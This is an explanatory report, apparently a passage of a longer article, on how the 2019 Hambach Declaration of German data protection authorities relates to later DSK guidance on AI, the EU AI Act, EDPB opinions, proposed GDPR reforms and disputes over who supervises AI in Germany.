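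The technical rules of 2019 are missing. The DSK did not ask users to document the origin of raw data, justify the type of model or run black-box tests. Most users of a chatbot could not have done the first two. The omission of black-box tests is harder to understand, because users could have run simple ones with only access to the system.

### The guidance of June 2025

A year later, the DSK addressed developers in its guidance on technical and organisational measures, which it adopted on 16 June 2025. In the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) press release, its chair Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, said the guidance shows manufacturers and developers how to take data protection into account from the start.

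The guidance is in substance a new edition of the 2019 paper, although the DSK cited neither that paper nor the declaration. The title is almost identical, the seven protection goals are the same, and the six stages have become four: design, development, introduction, and operation with monitoring. Some passages are nearly word for word the same, including a warning against training on arbitrary data in arbitrary amounts in the hope of finding a pattern. In one place the drafters even call the guidance "this position paper". But only readers who know the earlier documents can see from the text that the guidance descends from the 2019 paper and, through it, from the declaration. Heuking's *New guidance from the Data Protection Conference on the legally compliant use* (2025), a law firm's update for clients, said that the DSK had now set out specific measures of this kind "for the first time".

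Developers must still record the origin of their data and state in advance how they expect each type of data to influence the model. For recording origin, the Datenschutzkonferenz now recommends a standard format called datasheets for datasets. The rule on stand-in variables has become stricter. If the law forbids using certain data, such as health data, developers may not infer them from harmless data, even as an intermediate step. Read literally, this rule could hinder audits for discrimination, which sometimes estimate people's ethnic origin from their names or postcodes because nobody has recorded it.

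The preference for deterministic systems is now narrower in scope but no longer allows an exception for better performance. When an AI system supports decisions, the relevant parts of its output must be deterministic and reproducible. Decisions that significantly affect people may be based on probabilities but not on chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot might rate the same application differently on two occasions, which would not meet the requirement.

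The DSK dropped the duty to justify a neural network over a simpler model. It still describes explainable methods as helpful, but no longer tells developers to prefer them. It now advises them to favour models that need less personal data or can be retrained more quickly after an erasure request, provided they perform well enough. The change was probably unavoidable, since no decision tree can do what a language model does. But it weakens one of the few rules that put the declaration's demand for explainability into practice. The DSK also stopped using the term "black-box tests" and now refers to comparisons of performance across groups of people and to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

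The guidance keeps human intervention but offers more ways to implement it. In 2019 the system had to wait for approval before a high-risk decision took effect. That is now one of several options, which also include a minimum time that a person must spend on a case before confirming the result and an indication of how uncertain the output is. The guidance no longer states that AI may only prepare high-risk decisions.

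The most important additions concern personal data inside the model, which the declaration had not addressed. In 2019 the DSK had asked only that a model contain or reproduce no more personal data than necessary. Now, if a model produces information that was in its training data, the DSK generally assumes that the model contains it. Someone entitled to erasure can then demand that the developer remove it. The developer must train a new model without the data or remove the data from the existing one, a technique called machine unlearning, and prove that this has worked. Filters that block the output are acceptable only as a temporary solution.

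This rule is demanding because a training run can take months, as the DSK noted, and machine unlearning is still partly experimental. The authorities wrote that developers of high-risk systems may have to use methods still at the research stage, and that in especially risky cases even these may not be enough to justify operating the system.

The guidance also has two large gaps. The DSK excluded the legal questions raised by collecting training data from the internet, although it forbade developers to take data from websites that clearly object. It excluded systems built on someone else's model too, even though many companies develop AI applications this way.

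### Later guidance

The DSK partly filled the second gap on 17 October 2025 with guidance on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model consults an organisation's own documents before it answers. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz press release (2025), the method can make answers more accurate and allow organisations to use smaller models on their own computers, but it does not fix the problems of an unlawfully trained model. Transparency, purpose limitation and people's rights are again the main concerns, as in 2019. But the DSK called this its third publication on AI systems since 2024 and did not mention those from before 2024.

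State authorities now build on the recent guidance. LfDI MV's *Datenschutzkonformer und digital-souveräner Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit beschränktem oder minimalem Risiko* (2026), published in July by the data protection commissioner of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, is a practical guide for small public bodies and businesses. It draws on DSK guidance but deals only with systems of limited or minimal risk under the AI Act. An appendix covers AI agents.

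### Use in supervision and enforcement

It is unclear whether any authority has relied on the declaration in an audit, an order or a fine. The authorities have treated it as advice. In slides from a talk in Oslo, Marit Hansen, the commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, listed the declaration and the November 2019 resolution as tips for people who want "to know how to do it right" (Hansen, 2023, in *AI and Data Protection*).

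In the same talk Hansen described the German inquiry into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began in April 2023. OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU at the time, so every German state authority had jurisdiction, and Hansen recommended joint questionnaires. The questions covered the principles of data protection, the legal basis, people's rights, data protection by design and impact assessments, all of which appear in the declaration or the 2019 paper. They also covered the protection of children and data transfers, which the declaration does not address. The overlap is weak evidence that either document influenced the questions, because an authority investigating a chatbot under the GDPR would have to ask about most of these things. A fine or an order would also have to cite the GDPR, so the decision might not mention the 2019 paper even if an inspector had used it as a checklist.

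## Influence on German and EU law, 2019 to 2026

Many later texts on AI resemble the Hambach Declaration, but this is weak evidence of influence. Most of the declaration's ideas were already in the GDPR, so anyone who applied data protection law to AI would have reached similar conclusions. The evidence is stronger if the same person worked on both texts, and stronger still if the later text cites the declaration.

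The Datenschutzkonferenz, which adopted the declaration, explicitly based its technical recommendations of November 2019 on it. This is the clearest citation of the declaration, and it establishes an effect on guidance but not on legislation.

### The Data Ethics Commission and the Bundestag

The declaration's most likely route into German politics was the Data Ethics Commission. Kelber, one of its 16 members, said in a November 2019 speech published by the BfDI that he had brought the data protection perspective into its discussions. Marit Hansen, also a member, writes in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* that the commission met monthly and held a retreat in July 2019, so its work continued well after the Hambach meeting. Kelber and Hansen could therefore have drawn on the declaration.

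The Data Ethics Commission presented its final opinion on 23 October 2019. The opinion was 240 pages long and made 75 recommendations, according to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*. Its best-known proposal was to sort algorithmic systems into five levels by the harm they could do, with a full or partial ban at the highest level. The Hambach Declaration has no such scale, and its requirements apply to every AI system that processes personal data, including both film recommenders and systems that decide on loan applications.

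Like the declaration, the Data Ethics Commission started from human dignity in the summary of its opinion and wanted controllers to be able to account for what they do with data. But its first twelve recommendations do not mention the declaration. They all concern personal data, and cover matters such as manipulative design, insurance premiums based on surveillance, and the protection of children. The commission also thought the authorities were making too little use of existing law, and called for more staff and money for them.

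One of these recommendations was less welcome to the DSK's members. The commission wanted the German authorities to formalise their cooperation. If that failed, it said, the government should consider having a single federal authority supervise private businesses, an idea that came up again in 2026.

In her slides for a talk, *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, Hansen (2021) described the commission's opinion as material for the authorities' own work, which would mean that the commission influenced the authorities rather than the other way round. She added that the commission had considered all data, personal or not, and effects on groups and society as well as individuals. The relevant slide links to the declaration but does not present it as a source of the opinion.

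Contact with the Bundestag was looser. Its inquiry commission on AI, made up of 38 members of parliament and outside experts, delivered a report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020 after two years of work, according to the SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020). On 17 September 2019, the data protection commissioners of Rhineland-Palatinate and Baden-Württemberg had hosted six of its members, from four parliamentary groups and from outside parliament, at a public event in Ludwigshafen. The hosts' press release presented the declaration as background, but the hosts left the speaking to their guests. The event gave members of the inquiry a chance to learn about the declaration a year before they finished, but it is not evidence that they used it.

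On public security, German legislators have been moving away from the declaration. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Freiheit schützen* (2026), a resolution of 23 September, criticises a series of federal and state bills, raising the same concerns as the declaration's first two requirements. Some of the bills would let the police compare faces and voices with material from the entire internet, or identify people in public places by facial recognition. The data protection authorities warned that legislators were increasingly abandoning purpose limitation, and that officers might treat a match as correct and act on it, which blurs the line between human and automated decisions. Even an error rate of two in a thousand would produce 2,000 wrong results in a million comparisons.

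### The EU's own seven requirements

On 8 April 2019, five days after the Hambach meeting, the European Commission endorsed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They came from a high-level expert group it had appointed. The Europäische Kommission's *Schaffung von Vertrauen in eine auf den Menschen ausgerichtete künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), the policy paper in which it did so, lists them. The closest matches are as follows:

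| Hambach Declaration | EU expert group |
|---|---|
| AI must not turn people into objects | Human agency and oversight |
| Legitimate purposes and purpose limitation | No separate requirement |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| No discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Data minimisation | Privacy and data governance |
| Responsibility | Accountability |
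| Technical and organisational standards | Technical robustness and safety (in part) |
| No counterpart | Societal and environmental well-being |

The matching number is a coincidence. The expert group did not take it from the DSK, because it gave the Commission its revised draft in March 2019, before the DSK met. The DSK is also unlikely to have taken the number from the expert group, whose public draft of December 2018 had ten requirements.

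A simpler explanation for the overlap in content is that both groups started from European fundamental rights. The Commission itself noted that EU law, including data protection law, already contained several of the requirements. The differences reflect the groups' tasks. The expert group wrote voluntary ethical guidelines for all AI, so it included safety and the environment. The DSK interpreted a law on personal data, so it gave purpose limitation its own heading.

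The preamble to the EU's AI Act cites the expert group's guidelines and sets out each of the group's seven principles. It does not mention the Hambach Declaration.

### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, together with a policy paper, *Förderung eines europäischen Konzepts für künstliche Intelligenz* (2021). The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. Most other systems are subject to few or no requirements.

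This grading by risk is also the feature with the strongest case for a German source. In its February 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission described the Data Ethics Commission's five-level scale. Bitkom (2019) had attacked the Data Ethics Commission's proposals on algorithms as excessive on the day its opinion came out. The Hambach Declaration contains nothing like the scale, so the DSK cannot be credited with it, even indirectly through Kelber and Hansen.

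The Act and the declaration also differ in kind. According to the BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), a submission to the Bundestag, the AI Act sets product safety requirements, while the GDPR determines whether and how far someone may process personal data. For a hiring tool, the AI Act governs whether the tool is fit to be sold and used, while the GDPR governs whether the employer may use these applicants' data in it. A tool can therefore comply with one law but not the other. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the GDPR often does not apply to that company.

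The Act is more specific about data quality than the declaration. Providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data, whether personal or not, that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must check the data for bias. The authorities at Hambach had only warned that poor data can lead to discrimination.

The EU AI Act also addresses the unresolved conflict over using sensitive data to test for discrimination. Under Article 10(5), a provider may process data on ethnic origin or health to detect and correct bias if no other data will do, and must then delete them. The BfDI regards this as a data protection rule and asked the German legislature to state clearly that the data protection authorities are responsible for interpreting it.

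The Act's transparency duties apply mainly between companies. The provider of a high-risk system must give its user instructions that explain what the system can do and where it fails. An employer must also tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by a decision made with such a system can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. This right also covers decisions that a human makes with AI's help, for which the DSK could rely only on the GDPR's general principle of transparency. The Act thus gives part of the Declaration's third requirement a firmer basis, but only for high-risk systems.

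Human oversight also works differently. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it. The employer must assign this oversight to competent, trained staff. These rules should make hiring tools safer for everyone, but they do not entitle a rejected applicant to have a person review her case. That right comes from the GDPR, and the Hambach Declaration includes it in its first requirement.

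The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July. The amendment postpones them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Until then, the GDPR remains the main source of rules for German employers and lenders who use AI on people.

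### The European Data Protection Board

The DSK could also have influenced EU law through the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on the draft AI Act in a joint opinion of 18 June 2021, which the Act's preamble mentions. They called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places and wanted data protection authorities to supervise AI. Neither demand appears in the declaration, and EU legislators accepted each only in part.

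The German authorities have a voice on the Board. In December 2025, according to its minutes, the DSK decided to write comments for the German members of the Board's expert groups about the Commission's reform proposals (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2025). The minutes do not show that anyone used the same channel for the declaration in 2019.

The Board's most important text on AI so far is Opinion 28/2024 of 17 December 2024, which the Irish authority had requested. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer that claims anonymity has to show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The Board also accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interests, provided they need the data for their purpose and the interests of the people concerned do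 not outweigh the developers' interests. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, a company that later uses it may have to check how the developer obtained the data.

The declaration cannot have been the source of these answers, because the DSK had not dealt with the questions in 2019. The timing suggests that any influence ran from the Board to the DSK, which first set out detailed rules on personal data inside models in June 2025. In March 2026 the Board's technology group was working on guidelines on generative AI and data scraping, and on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, according to the DSK's minutes in *2. Zwischenkonferenz der DSK* (2026).

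### The authorities ask for new law

In 2019 the authorities derived their requirements from existing law, but by the end of 2025 they no longer thought this was enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including a new Article 88c, which would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in training sets or models despite efforts to keep them out.

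The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK) responded on 12 December with the resolution *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), which welcomed the general aim of more legal certainty. The DSK adopted it with 16 votes in favour, none against and one abstention, for which the minutes contain no explanation.

The authorities asked for new legal bases written specifically for AI, and gave three examples. One was personal data, including sensitive data, that developers collect automatically from websites. Another was data that an organisation collected for a different purpose and now wants to use for an internal model. The third was personal data that a model has memorised and processes whenever it runs. They wanted the same rules to state when such processing is prohibited.

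The second example shows the largest change. At Hambach the authorities had insisted that training AI on existing data must serve the original purpose or one compatible with it. Now they were prepared to let the legislature create a separate rule for such training, with safeguards. They no longer argued that the general principles were enough. The reversal was only partial, because they still wanted limits and had already written in 2019 that the legislature must set the essential conditions for AI.

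The authorities conceded in the resolution that the GDPR does not expressly oblige controllers to tell people that an AI system is processing their data. They proposed adding this duty to Articles 13 and 14, and a matching right to Article 15, under which people can request information. In the declaration's third requirement, they had derived extensive information duties from the existing text of the GDPR. A court may still agree with that reading, but the authorities evidently no longer wanted to depend on it.

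The last request concerns people's rights to have their data corrected or erased, and to restrict or object to its use. The authorities accepted that a controller may sometimes be able to fulfil these rights only with disproportionate effort, such as completely retraining a large language model. They asked the EU to look for substitutes that protect people equally well, but did not say what these should be. The resolution cites their stricter guidance of June 2025, which accepted output filters only as a temporary solution, but does not reconcile the two positions. If filters are the only workable substitute, people will have to trust them to always block the personal data that remains in the model.

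At the same meeting, the DSK unanimously adopted a second resolution, on making IT manufacturers responsible under the GDPR. This change would cover many software makers that the declaration could not.

The GDPR changes have moved more slowly than the AI Act amendment, which the Commission had proposed as a separate regulation. They were still under debate in June 2026, when the state data protection authorities published *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (2026). The authorities asked that any new rules on training include effective rights for the people concerned. They also warned that a general permission to reuse data for compatible purposes must not serve only the interests of companies. Industry groups such as the European AI Forum see the existing restrictions as the problem.

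### Who supervises AI in Germany

The AI Act lets each member state decide who enforces it. In May 2024 the DSK proposed its own members for the role, but the German government chose the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. The government argued in its bill, as quoted by the BfDI, that data protection authorities focus primarily on fundamental rights and have no experience in regulating products.

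Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal commissioner since 2024, called this a problematic generalisation. She pointed out that the AI Act takes the independence of data protection authorities as its standard for the most sensitive uses, such as policing, border control and the courts. The government wanted the Network Agency to supervise these uses too, at least at federal level. She wanted the Bundestag to make the rules on cooperation more precise, not to start again. Under her proposal, the data protection authorities would write binding guidelines for simple cases, and the Network Agency would have to consult them on complex ones.

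She could rely on a 2023 judgment of the EU Court of Justice in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The court held that an authority that has to examine data protection in its own work must coordinate with the responsible data protection authority and may have to wait for its decision. The bill already provided for cooperation in general terms.

The states were divided over the bill in March 2026, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz. The Bundestag scheduled the final vote for 11 June (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, then let the bill pass. The Network Agency took up its central role in implementing the AI Regulation at the end of July, according to its press release, *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026).

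In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision at the agency and called on it to build up capacity quickly. That may take some time. Moraht (2026) reported in August, in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, that the government planned no additional posts in the agency's department for digital services and platforms, despite its many new tasks. The government's point about experience is fair, since inspecting products is different from handling complaints, but an agency needs enough staff to do either well.

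A second dispute concerns data protection supervision itself. The governing parties agreed in their coalition treaty to combine the authorities' responsibilities in the interest of business. The state authorities unanimously opposed centralisation in their Stuttgart paper, which the federal commissioner did not sign. They argued that the German authorities had received well over 60,000 complaints in 2025, more than half of them about private bodies, and that moving this work would not reduce it. They also rejected the criticism that they are too strict, arguing that the Court of Justice has mostly been stricter, for example on SCHUFA's credit scores. The state authorities have an obvious interest in keeping their powers, but the SCHUFA judgment supports them on this point.

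They would instead write the DSK into federal law, give it a permanent office and make its majority decisions binding on its members wherever the law is the same throughout Germany. A future resolution like the Hambach Declaration could then commit all eighteen authorities to one interpretation. They would also give the federal commissioner responsibility for companies that, like OpenAI in 2023, serve the German market without an establishment in the EU.

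For companies, the outcome of this second dispute may matter more than the choice of the Network Agency. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an October 2026 blog post by a consultancy, argues that the data protection authorities are normally the more important supervisors for a business that uses AI. The consultancy earns money from data protection advice, but its argument is hard to dispute at present. The GDPR applies to almost any company that uses AI on its customers or staff, while the Network Agency cannot enforce the first of the high-risk duties until December 2027.
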